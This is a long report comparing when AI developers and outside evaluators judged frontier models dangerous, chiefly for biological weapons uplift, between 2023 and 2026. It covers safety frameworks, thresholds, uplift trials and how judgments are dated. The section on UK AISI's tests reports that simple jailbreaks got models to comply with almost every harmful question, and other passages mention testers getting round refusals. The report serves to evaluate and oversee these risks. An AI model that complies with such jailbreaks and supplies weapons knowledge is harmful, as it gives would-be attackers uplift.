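# When AI developers and outside evaluators judged models to be dangerous, 2023 to 2026

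## Who judges dangerous capabilities, and how two judgments are compared

Developers of the most capable AI models test each new one for abilities that could help someone do harm on a very large scale. They check whether it could guide a person through making a biological or chemical weapon, carry out cyber attacks, act for long periods without human control, or speed up AI research itself. Since September 2023, a growing number of these developers have also written down thresholds in advance, which are the levels of capability that require stronger safeguards or other action. A developer raises a flag when it announces that a model has reached a threshold, or that it can no longer show that the model is below one.

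Government institutes, nonprofit research groups and security firms test many of the same models that developers test, and some also review the developers' reasoning. Their findings form a second record of when AI models became dangerous and in what respect. The two records sometimes match, but in other cases an evaluator reached the developer's conclusion months earlier or later, or reached a different one. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what each party judged and when.

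### The developers' frameworks

By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework with commitments of this kind, and nine of them included capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR introduced the concept of such frameworks in 2023 and is also an outside evaluator, so it helped shape the form of the developers' judgments that it checks.

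The frameworks work in the same basic way. A developer starts with a way a model could contribute to a disaster, such as by helping a novice make a known pathogen. It works out what ability the model would need to do this, and sets that ability as the threshold. The developer then runs tests to estimate whether a model has the ability. If the tests indicate that it does, the developer must apply safeguards under the framework.

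Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Until February 2026 it sorted its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 is the level that recurs in the record. It combines classifiers that screen requests and answers for weapons content, access rules for vetted users, a continuing search for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and tighter security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

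Under a version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that predates the 2026 rewrite, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if they had passed one and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. When it was unclear whether a model was near a threshold, the company had to rule the capability out, which means showing that the model lacks it. If it could not, it could apply the safeguards anyway and say so, and the result was a precautionary flag. Ruling a capability in, which means showing that the model has it, takes different and usually stronger evidence. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even with no direct evidence that they had reached it, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

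The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's RSP changed the vocabulary more than the safeguards at this level. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections once a model reaches its chemical and biological thresholds. In its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic calls these two thresholds CB-1 (non-novel weapons) and CB-2 (novel weapons).

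Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, places a model at CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The company's older CBRN-3 threshold had almost the same wording but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. A 2025 flag under CBRN-3 and a 2026 flag under CB-1 therefore concern much the same ability.

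CB-2 is about a different kind of attacker. A model reaches it if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that now limits the development of new weapons, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy one without recruiting a world-leading specialist. Anthropic says that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that the specialists number in the hundreds worldwide, and that the weapon could cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The baseline for comparison is a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026, when it revised an earlier version.

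A company can meet Anthropic's AI research threshold in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. For that, Anthropic must observe or expect the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities to double, measured against two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the fastest progress it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

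Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of gains into one, and those gains multiply. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate would then mean a gain of roughly 9 × 9 = 81 in a single year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because doubling the input to research need not double its output.

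Under the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI scored each model before and after safeguards, and could deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. The current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has two levels. High means that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. Critical means that a model could open a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. Safeguards are then required during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release, so OpenAI may have to make a Critical judgment well before the public sees the model. OpenAI defines the two levels as follows in biology and cyber attack, the areas where they come up most.

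| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole production cycle of a threat with no human intervention |
| Cyber attack | The model removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | The model finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits for them unaided, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal alone |

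Some dangers fall outside these levels. When OpenAI cut the levels to two, it also set up research categories for areas that could pose severe risks but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. These include long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help. An evaluator can publish a finding on either one, but OpenAI has no High level to compare it with.

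Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by METR, defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of abilities at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody mitigates it. A model reaches the first such level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources. Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level, which a model should reach first, so that the company has time to look more closely and prepare safeguards. An alert is therefore a weaker statement than a High rating from OpenAI, and treating the two as equivalent would make it seem that Google DeepMind judged its models dangerous earlier than it did.

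The definitions also use different baselines. OpenAI's biology level compares a model with the tools of 2021, Anthropic's CB-2 with the AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's level with a world without generative AI. In a 2026 trial, the control group may have access to that year's internet, where AI-written answers are hard to avoid. Uplift over that baseline will tend to be smaller than uplift over any of the three developers' baselines. An evaluator could therefore find little uplift from a model, and its developer could declare the threshold crossed, without either being wrong.

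### The outside evaluators

Two of the evaluators are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, autonomous behaviour and the strength of their safeguards. Voluntary agreements with the large developers give it access to many models before release. Its cyber attack tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and concentrates on capabilities that affect national security, especially cyber and biological ones. CAISI also has agreements to test models before release, and it has tested Chinese models that were already public.

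METR, a nonprofit, measures how well models work on their own. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Developers have given METR early access to only some models, and METR also reviews some of the risk reports that companies write about their own models. Epoch AI, another nonprofit, tracks scores across many benchmarks. It works mainly with models that anyone can use, so its results usually come after a model's release. It also watches for saturation, when models score so high on a test that their scores no longer distinguish them.

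Three groups evaluate what models can do in biology. SecureBio writes and runs tests of practical laboratory knowledge, particularly in virology. Developers have had SecureBio test models before release, and they also run its questions themselves. RAND, the American policy research organisation, has studied whether models help people plan biological attacks, mostly using models already on the market. Active Site runs controlled laboratory trials in which novices attempt biology tasks with or without AI help. Each trial takes months, so the models tested are no longer new when the results appear.

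Irregular is a security company that tests models' ability to attack computer systems. It generally works for developers before they release a model, and they often publish its results in their own system cards.

A body can also judge a developer's case without running any tests. MCNAIR, for example, used only the published evidence to review Anthropic's conclusion that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. It found that the conclusion rested mostly on exercises in which the model failed to give testers strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. A reviewer working this way can find a weak step in the argument but cannot discover an ability that the developer's tests missed.

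### Capability, threshold and risk

Calling a model dangerous can mean at least three things: that it has a particular capability, that this capability crosses a written threshold, or that the resulting risk is large. Each claim needs different evidence, and two parties can agree on one but disagree on another.

A model's capabilities can be tested more directly than the other two, though the methods vary widely in cost and strength. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several large developers, describes three kinds of assessment. A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged, and may stop there if the new model is consistently weaker. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model supplies a skill that experts believe holds attackers back, such as laboratory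 technique. A threat simulation has people attempt a harmless stand-in for a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compares the two groups' success.

All three depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and computing budget to get a model's best performance. OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use. A model may therefore fail a test that it could have passed with better elicitation. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it found some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, though it thought it unlikely that they had missed much.

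A low test score is better evidence that a model is below a threshold than a high score is that the model has reached it. If a model does badly on a written virology exam, it is probably a poor guide for a novice who wants to grow a virus, and the developer has some ground for ruling the threshold out. If it does well, the novice may still fail in the lab, because practical skill, materials and time matter too. OpenAI likewise says that some of its tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that it has. As models improve, their scores become too high to help rule out a threshold long before there is proof that they have reached it, and developers then have to rely on expert judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the AI research threshold then in force, but wrote that confident rule-out was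 "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Besides capability, risk depends on factors such as who has access to the model, how well the safeguards hold, how many people would attempt an attack, and what rival models already offer. A less capable model whose weights anyone can download may therefore add more risk than a very capable one behind strong safeguards. Developers also do not always base their decisions on the thresholds alone. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from public release in 2026 because of its cyber capabilities, and the decision did not stem from any requirement of its policy, according to unofficial notes on the model's system card titled *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*. For a later model, Claude Mythos 5, gentic.news reports that Anthropic found CB-1 reached and CB-2 not reached, yet applied the protective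 measures for both. A record of the threshold decision alone would show a "no" on novel weapons, even though the company acted almost as if the answer were "yes".

The dispute over AI research in November 2026 shows how two parties can agree on some of the three and disagree on others. Anthropic had reported in August that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of AI progress "by less than a factor of 2", which is its threshold. METR read the unredacted report and published a review on 5 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the company's filings and METR's review, says METR calculated that the report's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, and thought the public version of the report understated the acceleration. Yet most of the relevant researchers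 at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then. The two organisations therefore used the same figures and leaned the same way on the threshold, but disagreed about how close Anthropic had come to it and how plainly the company had told the public.

A developer and an outside evaluator can also agree about risk while disagreeing about method. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarizes METR's position on an Anthropic risk report by saying that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Recording that exchange only as "agreed" or "disagreed" would leave out either the dispute over method or the shared conclusion about risk.

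### Dating a judgment

Every judgment has at least three dates, which can be months apart: the date of the test, the date the organisation made its decision, and the date the judgment was published.

Each date can be hard to establish. Testing often runs over weeks and covers several snapshots, versions of a model saved at different points in its training. The model a company releases may not be the one a tester first saw. Decision dates are mostly private, though documents sometimes help establish them. Zinner reports that Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus, filed on 2 November 2026 ahead of its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. If both filings were current when made, the decision fell within those eight days.

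Publication dates are the easiest to find, but a publication may describe the situation at an earlier date. Anthropic writes its risk reports as of a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. METR's review of 5 November covered the situation on 15 July, so a reader who dated METR's view of the threshold by the review would place it 113 days too late.

The date on which a model became dangerous is usually unknowable, and none of these dates records it. A developer may find one model below a threshold and a later model above it, which shows only that the crossing happened at some point between the two tests. The length of that gap depends on how often the developer builds and tests models. Anthropic's first policy committed it to testing every three months, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. With gaps that long, a claim that a capability arrived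 "in March" usually means only that a test detected it in March.

Both ends of the interval can also be uncertain. If weak elicitation made the earlier model look harmless, a model may have crossed the threshold before the interval begins. If the later judgment was a precautionary flag, the developer could no longer place the model below the threshold, but nobody had found it above, so the real crossing may come after the flag or may not have happened yet. Anthropic's wording on AI research also lets the company declare that threshold met based on what it expects. Zinner reports that it did so on 10 November, and that the filing based the determination on future models and the overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest released model, dated one day earlier, Anthropic stated that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".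 An outside evaluator who tests existing models cannot make a judgment based on expected progress, and a comparison of dates should not treat such a judgment as a test result.

With these cautions, the distance between two judgments on the same capability is a subtraction:

lag = developer's date − evaluator's date

The lag is positive if the evaluator came first and negative if the developer did. Both dates must be of the same kind. Suppose, for example, that a developer gives an outside evaluator early access to a new model that is almost ready for release. The evaluator finishes its tests on 3 March and finds the model above a threshold. The developer's tests end on 17 March with the same result. The evaluator settles its conclusion on 20 March and the developer on 25 March. The developer releases the model on 1 April with a system card that contains the flag. The evaluator's report needs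 further checks and comes out on 1 June.

| Kind of date | Developer | Evaluator | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test finished | 17 March | 3 March | +14 days |
| Decision | 25 March | 20 March | +5 days |
| Publication | 1 April | 1 June | −61 days |

The evaluator is two months behind the developer by publication date but two weeks ahead by test date, although neither the model nor the quality of either party's work changes between the rows. Mixing the two kinds of date widens the range further. The developer's test date minus the evaluator's publication date gives −76 days, and the developer's publication date minus the evaluator's test date gives +29. A writer could pick whichever figure suited their argument and cite a genuine document for it.

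A lag is evidence of how well the two parties detect danger only when it is large compared with the interval between their tests. Suppose the developer's previous model had tested below the threshold on 1 December. The threshold was then crossed at some point in the 92 days up to 3 March, and a lead of 14 days by test date mostly reflects who tested the model first.

The two judgments in the same invented case may also not be independent. The developer gave the evaluator the model, and the evaluator may well have reported its conclusion back on 20 March, five days before the developer decided. If so, the developer's flag is based partly on the evaluator's work, and their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be. Real developers do use such results. OpenAI, for example, lists third-party evaluations among the evidence it weighs when deciding whether a model has reached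 a threshold. Developers also influence evaluators. An evaluator with early access can start only when the developer allows it, and the terms of access may limit what it publishes and when. An evaluator may also rely on the developer's data, as METR did when it based its figure of 1.97 on Anthropic's own numbers.

Early access therefore makes the developer's and the evaluator's records more alike, because it tends to bring their test dates close together, regardless of either party's skill, and gives them some of the same evidence. Agreement between a developer and an evaluator who tested the same model before release is weaker confirmation than agreement with a group that tested the public model later, with its own tests and no contact with the company. When an evaluator has seen what the developer saw and still disagrees, missing information is a less likely explanation, and the two more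 probably interpreted the evidence or the threshold differently.

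## Biological and chemical weapons up to the first developer flags in 2025

The record on biological weapons begins on 25 July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first framework, when its chief executive Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could pose grave threats to national security within two to three years, above all in biology. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts, which examined whether AI models could supply the steps in producing a biological weapon that people cannot learn from Google or textbooks. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that, if developers did not add safeguards, models would fill in all of them in two to three years, between July 2025 and July 2026.

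Amodei called this a straightforward extrapolation. As a rough measure of an AI system's power, he multiplied the number of chips used to train it by their speed and by the effectiveness of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Over two years, that gives a gain of between 32 times (4 × 2 × 4) and 400 times (25 × 4 × 4). The calculation doesn't measure how much more biology a system would master with those gains. For that, Amodei had to rely on the six-month study, which nobody outside his private briefings for senators could check because he described it publicly only in outline.

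### Two experiments in January 2024

Six months later, OpenAI could cite only one published experiment that compared people using an AI model with people using the internet alone. It came from RAND, whose chief executive had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had researchers plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios, each with a different attacker: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, or a private military company. For each scenario, one team of three people had only the internet, and two other teams of three each had the internet and one of two unnamed AI models from the summer of 2023. The 12 teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

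Four biologists and four security specialists then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), for biological and for operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores into one for viability:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This kind of average lowers the score of a plan that fails on either operations or biology. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability was √(4.50 × 1.25) = 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

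Teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No team produced a plan good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of 2023 could not usefully help plan a biological attack, though they had not measured how far short the models fell.

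The experiment could have missed a real effect. Scores for the four internet-only teams ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, a spread six times as large as the difference RAND was trying to interpret. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. Their scores therefore partly reflect the model's safeguards, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model can do without safeguards.

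RAND also added three teams with different backgrounds, all with access to a model. Two knew little about biology or AI and produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans. Of all the teams in the study, these two were the most like the novices that developers' thresholds would later describe, but no similar team worked without a model, so nobody can tell whether the AI helped them. The third team, whose members were skilled at jailbreaking, produced the best plan, which scored 5.24. RAND attributed the plan's strong biology to diligent reading of the academic literature, not to the model. The plan also did not go through the final round of scoring, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

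On 31 January 2024, OpenAI published its own trial in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Of the 100 participants, 50 were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each person worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each stage of making and releasing a biological agent. Specialists from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

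| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (does the answer contain the key steps?) | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness (does it contain the necessary details?) | +0.82 | +0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the public version and spent time trying to get round its refusals. The students' smaller gain may therefore reflect the safeguards as much as the model's ability to help a beginner.

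The finding of no statistical significance depended on how OpenAI handled multiple tests. It ran a separate test for each task and each measure in each group. Running more tests makes a false positive more likely. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so ten tests would each have to meet a 0.5% level. It disclosed in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction.

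Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to the correction. Their objection is reasonable, because the correction guards against false alarms, and OpenAI itself wrote that missing a danger may be far worse than a false alarm in this kind of test. But singling out total accuracy after seeing the results would also mislead, unless OpenAI had named it in advance as the main measure. The size of the trial matters more than this dispute, because with 25 people in each arm it could have detected only a very large effect. OpenAI also said that nobody yet knew how large an increase would be dangerous.

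Walsh thought that both organisations had overstated their conclusions, since RAND had tested only planning and OpenAI only information gathering. He also pointed out that OpenAI gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later ones, so someone who made one early mistake could score about as low as someone who knew nothing. In January 2024, a developer and an outside evaluator agreed that nobody had shown a significant effect, but neither experiment could have excluded a moderate one.

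### Knowledge and weak safeguards

UK AISI tested the models directly, without human participants. Its *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, published in May 2024, reported how five models already in public use answered more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology. UK AISI ran the tests in April, according to its *Our fourth progress report*. Some questions covered textbook biology, and others required specialist papers, laboratory experience or knowledge of how to automate experiments. Experts with PhDs or relevant work experience answered some of the same questions, with web search and up to an hour for each.

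Most of the models did about as well as the experts. One was slightly weaker, and another gave incomplete answers more often. One model did better than the experts on questions about generating ideas in advanced biology, but models sometimes invented function names when asked to write code for laboratory robots. Only two experts answered the basic biology questions and only three answered the advanced chemistry ones, which limited those comparisons.

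The institute also found that simple jailbreaks worked on all four models it tried them on. Given five attempts, each model complied at least once with almost every harmful question, and the attacks did not noticeably reduce the quality of answers to a separate set of harmless questions. People the developers had meant to refuse could therefore get expert-level knowledge from the models. These tests did not measure whether that knowledge would help them make a weapon, and the institute was running trials with human participants to measure uplift.

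In December 2024, Aidan Peppin and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the evidence for biological risk was weak. They reviewed research on whether chatbots could help people find information and plan an attack, and whether specialised AI tools could help design new biological agents. They found the studies early-stage, often speculative, and limited in method and openness, and concluded that the literature did not point to an immediate risk from existing models.

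Their criticism fits the 2024 results. RAND and UK AISI did not name the models they tested, OpenAI kept its tasks private, and nobody had observed a novice doing laboratory work. But the developers' frameworks apply a different test to the same evidence. Peppin and colleagues wanted good evidence that models increase the risk, whereas Anthropic's policy required good evidence that a model near the threshold was still below it. Weak evidence therefore gives a sceptic reason to say that nobody has shown a danger, but it can also oblige a developer to apply stronger safeguards.

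### The developers' warnings and flags

Anthropic and OpenAI issued warnings a day apart in February 2025. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published on 24 February, Anthropic wrote that its tests showed a substantial probability that its next model would require ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February, assessed a product, built on an early version of the o3 model, that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI rated the product Medium for chemical and biological threats because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The company added that several of its tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices do the same, which would warrant a High rating, and that it expected its models to cross that line in the near future.

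The results behind this warning were mixed. The strongest version scored 62% on 350 questions from SecureBio about virology experiments that had gone wrong, 21 points more than the older GPT-4o. Every model OpenAI tested scored above the human average of 40%. On 108 questions about finding the error in a published laboratory procedure, the released version scored 28%, compared with 42% for the median PhD scientist. OpenAI also noted that its long-form questions on making biological threats were close to saturation.

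OpenAI released the finished o3 in April and did not flag it. Its Safety Advisory Group judged that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached High in any category, according to the *o3 and o4-mini system card*. Later that month, SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al.), a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. They gave expert virologists questions from their own specialities and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1%. o3 scored 43.8% on the full test and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

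The test measures how well a model advises on failed experiments. Troubleshooting had seemed a likely barrier for novices because people usually learn it through experience. The result removed one reason to believe that o3 was safely below OpenAI's High level, but it did not show that o3 had reached that level.

Anthropic raised the first flag, as a precaution, on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had passed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. Part of its evidence was an uplift trial, which Epoch AI criticised.

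OpenAI's next statement was another forecast. On 18 June, Axios reported in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company expected some successors of o3 to reach High. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it did not find it acceptable to wait for a biological threat event before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

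On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced that OpenAI would treat the product as High in biology and chemistry. This flag was precautionary too, since OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together take a model across it.

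The test scores alone would hardly have required this decision. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on SecureBio's 350 virology questions. It scored higher than any other OpenAI model at finding errors in laboratory procedures, but still below the median expert. On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, every model OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile PhD scientist, but none scored as high as the experts' consensus answers.

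Eight members of SecureBio also examined ChatGPT agent before release, using a version that would answer dangerous questions. They found it about as capable as o3 on tasks that did not depend on searching and combining sources, and better where searching helped. SecureBio chose ten very hard questions whose answers are scattered across the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Two virologists then spent about ten hours probing the agent and found that it could handle background, experimental design and protocols in a single request, and could locate obscure publications. SecureBio concluded that the agent had some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

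During two of SecureBio's tests in this assessment, the agent apparently switched from long searches to answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It scored below o3 on the questions SecureBio had selected from those tests, but these scores understate the model's ability.

Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with ChatGPT agent at OpenAI's invitation. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment because the model got some details wrong. Those errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. This is evidence against the agent having clearly reached High, which OpenAI defines by help to novices. However, the experts worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

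Google DeepMind followed on 1 August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer before answering. The company announced that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This was a weaker statement than Anthropic's or OpenAI's flag, because the alert threshold is reached before the critical capability level.

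### Who was ahead

| Published in 2025 | Judgment | Time since the first warning |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic: its next model may well require ASL-3 safeguards | 0 |
| 25 February | OpenAI: its models are on the cusp of High | 1 day |
| Late April | SecureBio: o3 outscores most expert virologists | About 8 weeks |
| 22 May | Anthropic: precautionary ASL-3 flag for Claude Opus 4 | 87 days |
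| 17 July | OpenAI: precautionary High flag for ChatGPT agent | 143 days |
| 1 August | Google DeepMind: alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 158 days |

Anthropic's warning came a day before OpenAI's, but Anthropic applied stronger safeguards under a written threshold 56 days before OpenAI did. Google DeepMind's alert came 15 days after OpenAI's flag. Each company announced its judgment when it launched a model, so these gaps partly reflect product schedules, and a gap of two weeks is weak evidence of which company recognised the danger sooner.

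SecureBio published its virology test paper about eight weeks after Anthropic's and OpenAI's February warnings, but about a month before Anthropic's flag and nearly three months before OpenAI's. These dates don't establish whether SecureBio or the developers saw the danger first. OpenAI had used SecureBio's questions in the tests behind its February warning, so SecureBio contributed to OpenAI's judgment before publishing its own paper.

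UK AISI has a better claim to having been ahead of the developers. It reported expert-level answers in chemistry and biology about nine months before the February warnings. It also says that in 2024 it first tested a model that surpassed biology PhD holders on one of its question sets. But these results concern knowledge, and UK AISI did not say in May 2024 that a model could help a novice make a weapon. Nor did SecureBio say in April 2025 that o3 had crossed OpenAI's threshold. The outside groups published important evidence early, but it was the developers who declared that they could no longer rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

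Amodei's forecast was fairly accurate on timing. Anthropic raised its flag 22 months after his testimony, two months before the period he had forecast began, and OpenAI raised its own eight days before the two-year mark. Anthropic's flag is weak confirmation because the same company made both the forecast and the judgment. OpenAI's is stronger evidence because it came from a competitor. Neither flag shows that a model could fill in all the missing steps, as Amodei had forecast. Both companies said only that they could not rule out a lesser ability, and the experts who tried ChatGPT agent in July 2025 still found errors that could delay an attacker by months.

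## What outside evidence has shown about biological risk since the flags

Whether Anthropic and OpenAI flagged their models at about the right time, in May and July 2025, depends on how much those models could help a novice make a biological weapon. Outside researchers have since published a good deal of evidence on this, and it is mixed. Tests of knowledge and written work suggest that models had reached the relevant abilities months before the flags, but the largest laboratory experiment found little clear benefit to novices from models of the same generation.

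### Epoch AI's review and the Opus 4 trial

On 13 June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic's flag, Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of what eight developers had reported about testing for biological risk. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing on whether they tested for it. The other four relied heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

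Three benchmarks came up most often: SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test; LAB-Bench, which covers the general skills of a biology research assistant; and WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge of the kind found in textbooks. Ho and Berg judged LAB-Bench and WMDP largely saturated and thought the virology test much more informative. They were especially doubtful about LAB-Bench's questions on errors in published procedures, because the test's writers had inserted the errors themselves and a real attacker could look up the correct version. OpenAI had also relied on questions of this kind.

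Anthropic, unlike Ho and Berg, counted the virology test among the saturated ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, it pointed out that even its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored above the expert average. Both views are defensible, because models were still far enough from a perfect score for the test to show which model was better, but they scored too high for the test to help rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

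Readers mostly had to rely on the developer's account of tests outside the public benchmarks. Ho and Berg's main example was Anthropic's uplift trial of Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

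| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threat analysis had indicated that an uplift of at least five times would create significant additional risk, and that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, within the acceptable range, and every participant made critical failures. Anthropic still considered the result too close to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it did rule this out for Sonnet 4.

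Ho and Berg could not make sense of the upper figure. Five times the control group's 25% is 125%, which a plan can score only if the scale goes beyond 100%, and Anthropic had not said whether it did. Anthropic also had not explained where the two figures came from or published the grading guide. Ho and Berg accepted that some of this secrecy might keep useful information from attackers, but doubted that this could justify withholding the range of possible scores.

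Anthropic also gave an alternative to the fivefold figure, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not explain the term in its account of the trial. If it means a score of 80%, the ratio is 80 ÷ 25 = 3.2, which leaves only a narrow band between acceptable and significant risk. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, the model-assisted group would have had to score 105%.

The trial was also too small to show with confidence whether Opus 4's true ratio was above or below 2.8. Dividing the low end of one range by the high end of the other gives 50 ÷ 38 = 1.3, and dividing the high end by the low end gives 76 ÷ 12 = 6.3. Both extremes are unlikely, but the true ratio could plausibly be above 2.8. Anthropic regarded written plans as a much weaker proxy for a real attack than the figures might suggest, because a plan leaves out laboratory skill, access to materials and persistence.

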